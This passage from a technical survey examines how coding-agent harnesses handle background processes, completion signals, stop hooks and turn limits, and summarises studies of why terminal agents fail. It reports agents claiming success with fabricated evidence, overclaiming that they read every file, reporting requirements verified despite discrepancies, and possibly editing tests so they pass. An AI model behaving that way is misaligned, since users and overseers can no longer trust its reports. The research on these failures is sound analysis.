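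The plain script did best among the methods that worked at every length. It watched the job, called the agent once and used less than a quarter of the board's tokens. This is the natural solution for a background process on the harness's own machine, because the operating system already notifies the harness when a process it started has ended, and the harness only has to forward the notification. A board becomes useful when the event happens elsewhere, or when an agent can describe it only in words. Interpreting those words introduces errors. In a separate simulation, the Board Keeper missed nine of 250 real matches, and an agent that never receives its message may wait indefinitely.

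An agent can also miss a notification if the process ends just before the agent asks to be notified. Hunt and colleagues prevent this by having the Board Keeper recheck past events whenever an agent registers a new request. A simpler manager can provide the same protection by keeping each task's final state, so that an agent that asks after the task has ended still gets an answer.

For a server, a notice on exit comes only when something has gone wrong. The agent instead needs to know when the server is ready, and the shell can do that polling within a single held call:

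```
timeout 30 bash -c 'until curl -s localhost:5000; do sleep 1; done'
```

This line requests the page once a second until the server responds, and stops after 30 seconds. It may make 30 requests, but the agent uses only one turn.

### Misjudging how long a process has run

Each check also gives the agent a chance to wrongly stop the process. Horstmann and colleagues found four cases in which an agent killed a training run after overestimating how long it had been running by a factor of 13 to 42.

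In one logged case, an agent started training in the background and worked on another script. When it came back, the output file was empty, so it listed the running processes with `ps aux`. The TIME column showed 458 minutes for the training process. That column gives processor time added up over all cores, and the training was using about 43 cores at once. The agent mistook the figure for elapsed time and concluded that the run had been going for 7.6 hours, when it had been going for 11 minutes. It killed the run and started again.

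A better status report would probably have prevented this. OpenDev's task list shows how long a task has been running, and so does `ps` if the agent asks for `etime`. The other source of evidence, the file, was empty. If a training script prints a line after each round, an agent can estimate the remaining time from its progress.

Even with correct times, an agent can make bad decisions. In another run, an agent stopped a training method after three rounds because the error seemed to have levelled off. The replacement started worse, but this time the agent let it continue because later rounds needed few resources and might improve.

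### Stopping a process and its children

A background command often runs as several processes. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts `python3 app.py`, and the application may start helpers that watch its files for changes. If the harness kills only the shell, the others can keep running. Linux lets a program avoid this by signalling a whole process group, which normally includes the first process and its descendants.

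To stop a task, OpenDev first sends SIGTERM to the task's process group, which gives programs a chance to save data and close connections. If the process is still running after five seconds, OpenDev sends SIGKILL, which a program cannot ignore. A process that has left the group, for example by starting its own session with `setsid`, does not receive signals sent to the group.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested whether the stop functions of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI work. They ran each product five times in containers, with a script issuing the tool calls in place of the model, so the results depend on the harness and not on a model's choices. After each stop, they looked in the container for the process instead of relying on the tool's reply.

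Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list in every run, but the process kept running. The task's identifier referred to the shell that had launched the command, not to the command's own process. When the shell ended, the operating system reassigned the orphaned process to init, the first process on a Linux system. Codex CLI stopped the task correctly by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI had no stop tool. It could list background processes, but its identifiers also referred to the launching shell.

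A false report that a process has stopped can mislead an agent. Suppose the agent started the web server before it corrected the range, then edits the file, stops the server and starts it again. If the old process is still alive, it holds port 5000, so the new server fails to start and the old one keeps serving a page that stops at 9. The test fails although the file is now correct, and an agent that trusts the report may look for an error in the corrected code.

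When an agent has no stop function, or the function doesn't work, it can use the shell's `kill` command, but it then risks terminating its own process. This happened in 2 of the 27 Claude Code runs in the neuroscience study. In the run for which Horstmann and colleagues give the log, the agent tried to stop a script called `fly_pipeline.py` by sending the kill signal to every process whose command line contained `fly_pipeline`. The study's setup had started Claude Code with the full task description, which named the script, in its command line. The pattern therefore matched the agent's own process, and the run ended in the middle of the task.

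Twelve steps earlier, the agent had seen the script's process number, 6230. A kill command with that number would have stopped the script without killing the agent, although it might have left child processes running. Killing by pattern also stops the children, but it stops any other process that matches too. Killing by an identifier for the whole process group avoids both problems, which is a good reason to have the harness keep track of processes.

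### Processes left behind

Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Gemini CLI leave background processes running when they exit, while Codex CLI stops them. They tested one version of each product in non-interactive mode and told the vendors about the surviving processes, so later versions may behave differently.

In the web-application example, process 124 would continue to serve the page after the agent had reported its work complete. On a developer's laptop, it would occupy port 5000 until the next restart, and the next agent to try that port would get an error it had not caused. A leftover training run is worse, because it can use processors and memory for hours. None of the three products offers a memory limit for tasks, so only the limits of the machine or container would stop it.

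Killing every background process on exit can also be wrong. A user who asks an agent to set up a server usually wants it to keep running afterwards. The harness can't tell from a process alone whether the user wants it kept, but the agent could mark the ones to keep when it starts them. The harness could also list the remaining processes for the user at the end.

In Sema Code, all the agents in a session share one abort control, so a single cancellation by the user reaches every active helper agent. Stopping the agents does not by itself stop a server that one of them started earlier. To stop the server too, the harness needs a record of each process and its descendants.

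Li and colleagues propose task identifiers that cover a process and its descendants, and a stop function that verifies the result. An agent can already do part of this verification itself. After it stops the web server, `curl localhost:5000` should fail to connect. If the command still returns the page, a server is still running, even if the stop tool reported success.

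## How an agent signals that it has finished

In the web-application example, `pytest test_app.py` ended with exit code 0, and the agent then told the user that the page showed all ten numbers. Neither the command's successful exit nor the agent's claim guarantees that the task is done. If the test had checked only that the page loads, the command would have succeeded and the agent would have made the same claim even though the page still stopped at 9. An agent can also keep editing after the page is correct.

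A harness can detect that a command has ended or that the agent claims to have finished, but it usually cannot detect that the task is done. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses, found no harness that shows the agent the acceptance criterion during the run. The agent has to devise its own check, so the evidence for its claim also comes from the agent. In three runs the agent noticed a discrepancy, blamed something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test program, and still reported every requirement as verified. The user in the web-application example made completion easier to check by supplying a test.

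### Forms of the finish action

mini-SWE-agent has no tool except bash, so its finish action is also a shell command:

```
echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT
```

The harness ends the run when a command's output starts with this marker, according to Gulati. The prompt tells the agent not to combine the marker with any other command, because the order would matter:

- `pytest test_app.py; echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT` prints the test report first. The output doesn't start with the marker, so the run continues.
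- With the two commands swapped, the output starts with the marker and the run ends even if the test fails. The agent never sees the result.

Because the harness checks command output for the marker, an agent can also end the run by accident if it runs `cat` on a file whose first line is the marker. This is unlikely in an ordinary project, but it could happen to an agent repairing mini-SWE-agent, and an attacker could plant such a file. A missing marker may be the more common problem. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of agents' progress reports, 1.6 percent of the runs that used a marker stopped on a premature claim, and 22.7 percent stopped with the marker missing.

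*Endless Terminals* reserves a command instead. The agent puts a single word where the shell command would normally go:

```
<command>done</command>
```

The harness looks for `done` only in the model's reply, so files and program output cannot end the run. But `done` also closes a loop in bash, so an agent that typed a loop into the persistent shell one line per turn would end the run when it typed the last line. *Endless Terminals* instructs the agent to give one complete command per turn, which makes this unlikely.

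A finish tool with fields lets the agent give more information. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots by writing code, has a tool with a report and a claim of success or failure. For the web page, a call could look like this:

```
done(report="The page shows 1 to 10.", success_claim=True)
```

The agent is supposed to call this tool when the task is complete or when it can't proceed, and a field in the call lets it stop without claiming success. mini-SWE-agent's marker has no such field. The agent can still claim success when it has failed, or failure when it has succeeded, and it may never make a claim at all. Of the 70 attempts without a claim in *CodeActionBench*, 69 had reached a budget limit and one had left the field empty.

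In Terminus 2, the finish action is an optional field in the agent's ordinary reply. The prompt printed in *Terminal-World* allows the agent to send commands and declare completion at the same time:

```
"commands": [{"keystrokes": "pytest test_app.py\n", "duration": 5}],
"task_complete": true
```

Here the agent declares success before seeing the test result. If it leaves out the completion field, the harness treats it as `false`, so just writing "the task is complete" in its analysis doesn't end the run.

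The last form needs no special text at all. In Codex, as in step 6 of the worked example, a reply without a tool call ends the loop:

```
The page now shows all ten numbers.
```

Ending the loop when the model sends a message without a command suits a conversation, because the same rule covers finished work, a question to the user and a plain answer. But the harness can't distinguish between these cases. If the model writes "Next I will run the test" but omits the command, the loop ends. A user who is watching can reply "go on", but an unattended run stops there.

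OpenJarvis, an open-source project, uses this form in its variant of mini-SWE-agent. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness collects the agent's changes with `git diff`. On its own, that command leaves out new files not yet added to git, so a harness that relies on it has to add them first or lose them.

GitHub's *The agent loop* describes how its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, uses separate signals for the end of the loop and the model's claim that the task is complete. The harness always sends `session.idle` when the loop ends, but it sends `session.task_complete` only if the model has called a tool to declare the task complete, optionally with a summary. In ordinary conversation the model often just answers and stops, so a program that waits for `session.task_complete` may wait forever. If the program instead treats `session.idle` as success, it will count every unfinished run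 as a success.

### Asking the agent to confirm

Terminus 2 accepts that a task is complete only after the agent sets `task_complete` to true in two consecutive turns, according to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026). In the example above, the agent therefore sees the screen before it has to confirm. If the test has failed, the agent can leave the field out of its next reply and continue working. If the test is still running, the agent should wait.

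Asking the agent to confirm that it has finished requires one more model call and protects well against a claim made too early. It helps less when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the agent sees the same history again and will probably confirm.

SWE-agent can add a review step. The first `submit` returns the agent's changes with a short checklist, which includes rerunning the reproduction script and then removing it. Only a second `submit` ends the run. Showing the changes is especially useful for catching leftover files, because the agent may have forgotten a temporary script it created 40 steps earlier.

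When an agent tries to finish, OpenDev checks the agent's own to-do list. If items are open, the harness reminds the agent of them and continues the run. It gives at most two reminders, so an item the agent can't complete doesn't keep the run going indefinitely. The check covers only the list, so an agent can still pass by ticking off an item without doing the work or by leaving "run the test" off the list.

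Copilot CLI has an autopilot mode that works without a user. If the loop ends and the model has not called the completion tool, the harness adds a message telling it to stop planning and start implementing, and not to declare completion while errors or steps remain. Without that last instruction, the model's easiest response would be to call the tool with the work unfinished.

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such requests improve the work by comparing eight ways of reopening a run at completion, using seven coding models. Asking the agent to inspect its changes raised the average score on a selection of Terminal-Bench tasks by 0.7 percentage points. Rejecting the completion and telling the agent to continue raised it by 2.1 to 6.0 points, but these runs cost 1.60 to 1.76 times as much as runs without any such step. The best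 result came from a version that intervened earlier, which left the agent time for repairs.

The extra work sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. In one task, a rejection led an agent to discover that its search pattern missed dates placed before an internet address, and it fixed the pattern. In another, a request to recheck led an agent to test a website by publishing pages on it. The agent left the pages there and failed a task that it had passed without the request.

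A separate reviewer did better for less money. Zhang and colleagues had a cheaper model start with a fresh context, run its own checks in the sandbox and report problems to the agent. The four versions of this review gained 5.9 to 9.5 points at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. In one run, the agent's translation of an accounting program had passed all the agent's own checks, but the reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the translation wrote a minus sign where the original program wrote none.

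Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against asking the main agent to recheck its work at the end. That advice seems right for requests that contain no new information, which is what they tested. It applies less to a harness that runs a test itself and sends back the failure, because the agent then learns something specific, as it did from the reviewer.

### Hooks that block the finish

A stop hook is a user's own check, often a script, that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to finish. For the web application, the script could be:

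```
#!/bin/bash
if ! pytest test_app.py > /tmp/test.log 2>&1; then
  echo "The test still fails. Read /tmp/test.log." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

In Claude Code, a hook script can prevent the agent from stopping by exiting with code 2, and the model receives the error message as the reason to continue, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. The script can instead print a structured reply with the decision `block` and a reason. Codex accepts both forms and, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, turns the reason into a new user prompt. Copilot CLI also has a hook that can force the agent to continue, according to GitHub's documentation.

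The hook above replaces the agent's claim with a test result, but that result is only as reliable as the test. The agent can edit `test_app.py`, so a careful user would keep a copy of the test where the agent can't change it.

A hook can also keep an agent running when the agent has no way to succeed. For example, if another user's program occupies port 5000 and the agent isn't allowed to stop it, the test fails every time and the hook blocks every attempt to finish. Claude Code overrides the hook after eight continuations in a row, but it restarts the count whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that keeps replying that it can't continue will therefore reach the limit, but one that reruns the test after each rejection won't.

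Both products pass the script a field called `stop_hook_active`, which shows whether a hook has already made the agent continue. A script can use it to block once and then let the agent explain the problem to the user. In Codex, a hook that returns `continue: false` overrides any others that would make the agent continue. Codex stops waiting for a hook after 600 seconds by default, so a long test suite may need a higher limit.

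Claude Code has a `/goal` command for users who don't want to write a script. The user types a condition, such as "`pytest test_app.py` exits 0". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model reads the conversation after each turn and judges whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet, or can never meet it. The third verdict solves the port problem by letting the run end as a failure. The small model can't run commands or open files. It relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation, so the user should name a check whose output will appear there. Codex also has a `/goal` command, which OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends for long work with a verifiable stopping condition.

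Claude Code doesn't run the stop hook when the user interrupts the agent or when the model's service returns an error. After an error, Claude Code runs a different hook that can log the failure but can't make the agent continue.

### Limits on the run

An agent may never send its finish action, so harnesses also limit the run. mini-SWE-agent stops when it reaches a step or spending limit and records `LimitsExceeded` instead of `Submitted`. The harness records `Submitted` after checking only that the marker appeared, although Gulati describes this status as successful completion.

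During training, *Endless Terminals* allows 16 turns and 16,000 tokens for the whole conversation. A single reply can contain up to 2,048 tokens, but to use all 16 turns, an agent has to average fewer than 1,000 tokens per turn, including the commands' output. A separate timeout ends the environment after five minutes. For evaluation, the limit rises to 64 turns, and the harness shortens the history when it no longer fits.

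After the agent sends `done` or reaches the turn or token limit, the harness runs the hidden tests in the container. The agent gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. An agent that repaired the page by turn 5 and then used up its remaining turns on harmless checks would get the same reward as one that stopped at once, so the training doesn't directly reward stopping at the right time. A run that reached its limit may still have succeeded.

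The right limit on turns depends on the task, and a default may be too high to have any effect. Harbor's documentation of the current version, *Terminus-2*, gives a default maximum of 1,000,000 turns. At ten seconds per turn, an agent would need almost four months to reach it, so in practice a time limit on the task has to end the run.

Limits can also undo the benefit of a late check. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the reviewer correctly found that a program didn't clean up after a cancelled task, but the 45-minute limit ended the run before the agent finished the repair. A harness that reviews the work at the end needs to reserve time to fix the problems the review finds.

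### The server that is still running

In the web-application example, the agent is ready to finish, but process 124, the server, is still running. If the user had wanted only a corrected `app.py`, the server would have been needed only for testing, and the agent should stop it.

The actual request was to make the test pass, however, and if the agent stops the server, the next person to run the test will see it fail. The better choice is to leave the server on and say so:

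```
The page now shows all ten numbers and test_app.py passes.
The server is still running on port 5000 (process 124).
To stop it, run: kill 124
```

Whether a server keeps running after the agent finishes depends on the harness. In *Endless Terminals*, running processes persist between commands and the hidden tests run in the same container, so the server would still be running during the tests. Codex CLI, in the version that Li and colleagues tested, stops background processes when it exits, so the message above would stop being true when Codex exited. The agent would need to start the server through a system service that doesn't depend on Codex, or tell the user how to start it.

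Claude Code gives its stop hook a list of background tasks that are still running. For the server, an entry could look like this:

```
{"id": "task-001", "type": "shell", "status": "running",
 "description": "web server", "command": "python3 app.py"}
```

The hook also receives the agent's final message, so a script could stop the agent from finishing if a server is running and the message doesn't mention it. The list may not include a server that the agent started with an ampersand inside an ordinary command, because the harness treated that command as finished in step 3. If the user relies on this check, the agent should start servers with the tool's own background option.

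The `/goal` command has a problem with servers. Claude Code skips the evaluation whenever a background command is still running at the end of a turn, on the assumption that its result is still to come. That makes sense for a build, but a server never finishes, so the goal can stay open after the test has passed. After 30 minutes, Claude Code can send the agent a list of running tasks and ask it to check them and stop any that are stuck. If the agent stops the server, the evaluation can go ahead. The small model finds the earlier test result in the conversation and may declare the goal achieved, although the test would now fail with the server stopped.

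One way to avoid this is to make the server part of the test:

```
python3 app.py > server.log 2>&1 & pid=$!
sleep 2
pytest test_app.py; code=$?
kill $pid
exit $code
```

Saved as a script, these lines start the server, wait two seconds for it to get ready, run the test and stop the server. The script returns pytest's exit code, not `kill`'s, so a failed test still counts as a failure. The old process 124 has to stop first because it still holds port 5000. After that, the user, a stop hook or a grader can run the script at any time, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent left running.

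## What recorded runs show about failure

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench tasks for *Failure as a Process* and marked where each of the 1,184 failed runs went wrong.

The runs combine seven models with three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which starts a new shell for every command; OpenHands, which keeps one environment open; and Terminus 2, which types into a terminal. The models, all from 2025, are Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. Other researchers had already published about 71 percent of the runs, and Zhao and colleagues ran the missing combinations.

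Running all 240 tasks in each of the 21 combinations would have given 5,040 complete runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. Zhao and colleagues then kept only the 89 tasks that allowed a comparison across all the combinations. The runs they dropped include timeouts, so the data may be missing runs in which the terminal froze until time ran out. The study may therefore understate failures that involve waiting and background processes.

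Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run. Two people then read each full trajectory independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). But both readers started from the same draft, which may have made them agree more often.

### Three points in a failing run

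Zhao and colleagues marked three steps in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, led to the failure. Its median position was step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent made no successful recovery. The median was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong. The median was about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and a typical one went wrong about a quarter of the way through. The agent often had little time to correct the mistake. In 39 percent of failed runs, lock-in (the point after which the run could not recover) came at the same step as the decisive error, and the median gap between the two was one step. However, 239 failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

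In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside a git repository, a directory whose changes the program git records.

1. At step 2, the agent searched for the repository and tried to change to it with `REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`. Nothing came back. The agent assumed that it was now in the repository, but it was still in `/app`.
2. At step 6, it tried to create a branch, again without any output. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in here because the agent never questioned its location afterwards.
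3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote the site's pages in the wrong directory. No error appeared, since files can be written in any directory the agent has access to.
4. At step 23, it ran `git add -A`, and git replied that this was not a git repository.

Step 2 probably produced no output because `find` had no matches. In that case `dirname` receives an empty string and prints a dot, which stands for the current directory. The shell then runs `cd .`, which succeeds but stays in the same directory. The exit code would have been 0, so a harness that reports exit codes wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but running `pwd` would have. The lack of output at step 6 is harder to explain, because git normally prints an error outside a repository. Terminus 2 may have captured the screen too early.

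The lock-in label means only that the agent did not recover. At step 23 it might still have found the repository and moved the pages into it, and Zhao and colleagues say they do not know whether recovery was impossible.

They also tested whether another model could spot lock-in during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs, cut off at various points, without knowing how they ended. Its alarms were correct 82 percent of the time, but it caught only 18.2 percent of the runs that had already locked in. With the task's main requirements added to its prompt, it caught 28.8 percent. The improvement was largest, from 3 to 22 percent, where the agent had ignored a requirement, because a monitor can't spot that mistake without knowing the requirement. Even so, it flagged fewer than 9 percent of failures before lock-in.

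### Misused information and missing skill

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9 percent of the decisive errors to misuse of information that the agent had or could have obtained. More than half of these errors, 30.7 percent of the total, were false premises, in which the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. In another 14.9 percent of the total, the agent ignored or forgot a requirement. In the rest of the misuse errors, it misread output, ignored contrary evidence or acted before making a basic check.

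Lack of skill accounts for 32.8 percent of failures. In most of these, the agent didn't know enough about the subject or a tool. In others, it had a reasonable plan but couldn't carry it out. The remaining 9.4 percent of failures come mainly from obstacles in the environment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro in mini-SWE-agent had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared`. It first ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, where `sudo` asks for administrator rights. The shell printed `sudo: not found`, which means only that `sudo` isn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message. This time the message came from the second command, after `mkdir` had created the directory. The agent missed this and built the directory under its home directory instead. In its final check, it inspected that directory and found all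 the permissions correct.

Zhao and colleagues count this as a false premise, but it could also be a lack of knowledge about `sudo`, so the line between misused information and missing knowledge is partly a matter of judgement. Misused information was still the largest category in all 21 combinations, with shares from 44 percent for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. One quick command could have prevented many of these errors, such as `pwd` for the website or `ls -ld /srv/shared` for the directory.

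### Responding to an error

Successful runs also contain errors. Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares harnesses on realistic workflows, found errors in 403 of 1,400 runs with full marks, or 29 percent. The two studies used different tasks, models and definitions of an error, so neither figure is a general rate.

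Error signals appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. Agents reacted to at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs, but they did so before lock-in in only 37 percent of failed runs.

Part of this gap probably comes from the method. A successful run has no lock-in, so a reaction at any step counts. In a failed run, only reactions before lock-in count, and the first visible sign typically comes after lock-in. The successful runs may also include more of the easier tasks, where an error message points more directly to the repair. Still, ignoring a clear error message plausibly makes failure more likely.

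After lock-in, agents stopped quickly in only 18 percent of failed runs. In 24 percent, they mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these attempts used 39 percent of all steps taken after lock-in. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. A harness could therefore ask the agent to reconsider its diagnosis after about ten steps on one repair, though Zhao and colleagues did not test such a rule.

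In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fake evidence. In 84 percent of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it usually followed the failure rather than causing it. A user who reads only the final message is worse off than if the agent had honestly reported the failure.

Newer models also give misleading reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked agents running on twelve models to review a set of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. This category is much broader than fabricated evidence, so the figure doesn't show that agents have become less honest since 2025. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything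 missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

### Pass rates by model and harness

The table gives the percentage of runs that passed in each of Zhao and colleagues' combinations. The last row gives the mean of each column.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 | 45 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Devstral 2 | 36 | 31 | 41 |
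| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 35 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| Mean | 30 | 34 | 38 |

Each figure is based on about 85 runs, so chance alone could easily move it by five points, and most of the differences between neighbouring figures are unreliable. The range for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 19 to 40 percent, is too wide to dismiss as chance.

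Terminus 2 has the highest mean, but the harnesses also differ in their prompts, tools and handling of long histories, so this doesn't show that typing into a terminal works better than starting a new shell for each command. GPT-5 did best in OpenHands, and the harness made little difference for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder.

The pass rates are out of date. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) give 87.4 percent as the best result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version with different tasks. The main kinds of failure have changed less. Suvarna et al. compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much stronger one, and found that all three often repeated steps, disobeyed the task's specification and checked their work poorly, though the small models did so more often.

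*CLI-Universe* (2026), a system for generating terminal tasks, used a model to assign one main cause to each failure on Terminal-Bench 2. For the leading models, that cause was usually inadequate verification. Claude Opus tended to run checks that were too shallow, while GPT tended to skip checks.

### Which errors agents recover from

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to repair its own failed runs. They restored the environment left by a failed attempt, let the model continue from there several times, and rewarded the continuations that passed the tests. The full training raised the model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2 to 34.8 percent.

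They then sorted the errors in its runs into five types and measured how often the model recovered:

- Planning errors: the agent misunderstands the task or chooses the wrong approach.
- Tool-use errors: it runs a wrong command or omits a necessary one.
- Implementation errors: it writes faulty code or configuration.
- Verification errors: it misses a fault because its check is absent, inadequate or misread.
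- Resource-management errors: it wastes time or steps, or loses control of its processes.

Even after training, the model recovered from at most 32 percent of errors in every category except tool use. In *Harness-Bench*, agents recovered after 89.8 percent of the tool errors. Wrong commands are probably easier to repair because the shell usually reports them at once, whereas a wrong plan can produce commands that all run without an error.

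The labelling rules make recovery look somewhat rarer than it was. If an agent fixed one implementation error but left another that contributed to the failure, the whole run counted as unrecovered for that error type. A model assigned the labels, and people checked them.

In one published case, the agent had to start QEMU, a program that simulates a whole computer, and make the simulated machine reachable through port 2222. An early launch left a background QEMU process holding that port, so the next launch failed. Xie and colleagues let two versions of the model continue from this state.

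The version with standard training changed the processor and network options and kept getting the same error. It tried to kill the old process with `pkill -9 qemu-system 2>/dev/null || true`, which hides any error, so the agent couldn't tell whether the kill had worked. The version with recovery training noticed that something was already listening on port 2222, traced it to process 660 and killed that process by its number. It then corrected an invalid processor name and started QEMU.

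Another case shows that a passing check can be meaningless. The agent had to write a web page that opens an alert by itself. It ran `python /app/test_outputs.py && echo "SUCCESS"`, and the shell printed `SUCCESS` but no test results. Python had probably loaded the test functions without calling them, which also ends with exit code 0. The version of the agent with standard training submitted the page. The other version opened the page in a real browser because the test results were missing, and found no alert. Its next attempt at the page had no alert either.

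Xie and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and their model is small. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured detection and repair separately in ten newer models, all run in Terminus 2. They identified the first complete solution in each run, replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh container and ran the hidden tests there to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

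The agents checked their first solution in 99.5 percent of cases. They detected 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4 percent of those they detected. When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 51.5 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues counted any check that produced evidence about the task, so many of the checks may have been superficial. If so, these figures are consistent with the skipped checks in *CLI-Universe*.

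Stronger models were better at repair but not at detection. GPT-5.5 detected 50 percent of its wrong solutions and repaired 75 percent of those. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that Xie and colleagues started from, detected 70 percent and repaired 24 percent of those. GPT-5.5 makes fewer mistakes, and the ones it makes may be harder to detect.

### Details lost in summaries

An agent can also fail because its context window no longer contains the task's details. In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) examined 146 failed runs of a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained for terminal tasks. They attribute 47.3 percent of the failures to details lost when the harness summarised the history. In another 32.9 percent, the agent's own checks missed cases that the hidden tests covered. The rest ran out of steps or repeated a failing approach. The agent had marked the task as complete in 80.1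 percent of the 146 runs.

In one run, the agent had to design primers (short pieces of DNA) using only the letters A, C, G and T. The run lasted 221 steps, and the harness summarised the history 11 times. The agent finally submitted a primer with `NNN`, a placeholder for any three letters, in the middle. It still had the reason for leaving a gap there but had lost the rule about permitted letters.

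Pan and colleagues also found that the success rate was 54 percent in runs without a summary, 31 percent in runs with one or two, and 14 percent in runs with six or more. This pattern would appear even if summaries did no harm, because hard tasks take more steps and so lead to more summaries. The model's limit of 37,888 input tokens also made summaries unusually frequent. An agent with a larger context window would reach its limit less often, so the 47.3 percent figure does not apply to it.

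Experiments confirm that summaries cause harm. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that controls simulated applications through function calls. At 590 points where the harness had summarised the history, they restored the applications to the same state and let the agent continue once from the summary and once from the unsummarised recent history. The agent's next action failed more often with the summary, by about 11 percentage points. The task was the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

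In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through a successful run, they replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long and let the agent continue. It then solved an average of 56.7 percent of the tasks across twelve summarising models, and 68.5 percent with the best, Claude Opus 5. Some of this drop may have occurred because the agent had to finish in no more actions than the original run had needed.

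In the coding tasks, a late summary did less damage than an early one. The agents solved 64 percent when the summary came a quarter of the way through and 86 percent when it came three-quarters of the way through, when much of the work was already in the files. Even with no history or summary, the agents finished 72 percent of the coding tasks from the late point. An agent on a long terminal task could therefore write the requirements and its decisions to a file, where a summary can't remove them.

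### From a label to a cause

In another of Pan and colleagues' cases, the agent got stuck in a pager and sent the same useless keys for 699 consecutive steps. They accurately classify the run as a repetitive loop, but that label doesn't show that the interface may have contributed to the failure as much as the model did. The same model might never have got stuck there with mini-SWE-agent, which configures programs not to open a pager and stops commands that wait too long.

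Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no label based on a finished transcript can separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. For claims about an agent's history, they ask researchers to restore a saved state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. Researchers could test the interface in a similar way by restoring the website run to its state after step 2 and continuing it many times, half of them in a harness that prints the current directory after every command. If the runs in that harness succeeded more often, the missing information would be a cause of the failure. Zhao and colleagues ran no such test and call their comparisons between systems observational.

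An agent's failure to recover from an error is poor evidence that recovery was impossible, so lock-in needs a separate test. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) looked for a way to repair each of 129 errors from agents' own runs. It demonstrated a repair for 57 by carrying it out, proved that 15 were impossible to repair and left 57 undecided. For 12 of the errors with demonstrated repairs, none of the twelve models tested made a correction, even when given guidance. The agents used function calls in customer-service and app tasks, so the proportions may be different in a shell.

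Benchmark runs also leave out much of ordinary work. A Terminal-Bench agent works alone in a container. In one run, the agent built a website in the wrong directory, and a user watching it might have stopped it long before step 23. Real projects bring other difficulties, such as unclear requests and services that other people are using.

A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each with a fixed sequence of actions. When tools failed 20 percent of the time, 20 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, although the saved data were identical. The saved state omitted the position of the random-number generator, and all 24 runs matched once they restored that too. For an agent with a shell, the saved state would also have to include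 every running process. Copying only the files would restore `app.py` but not the server that was running it.

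## Comparisons of command-line interfaces

The `sed` edit in the web-application example didn't show the agent whether it had changed anything. A command built for language models could instead show the changed lines, or reject an edit that breaks the program. Researchers disagree about whether agents still need such commands, and many published comparisons can't settle the question because the systems they compare differ in much more than their commands.

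### The case for special commands

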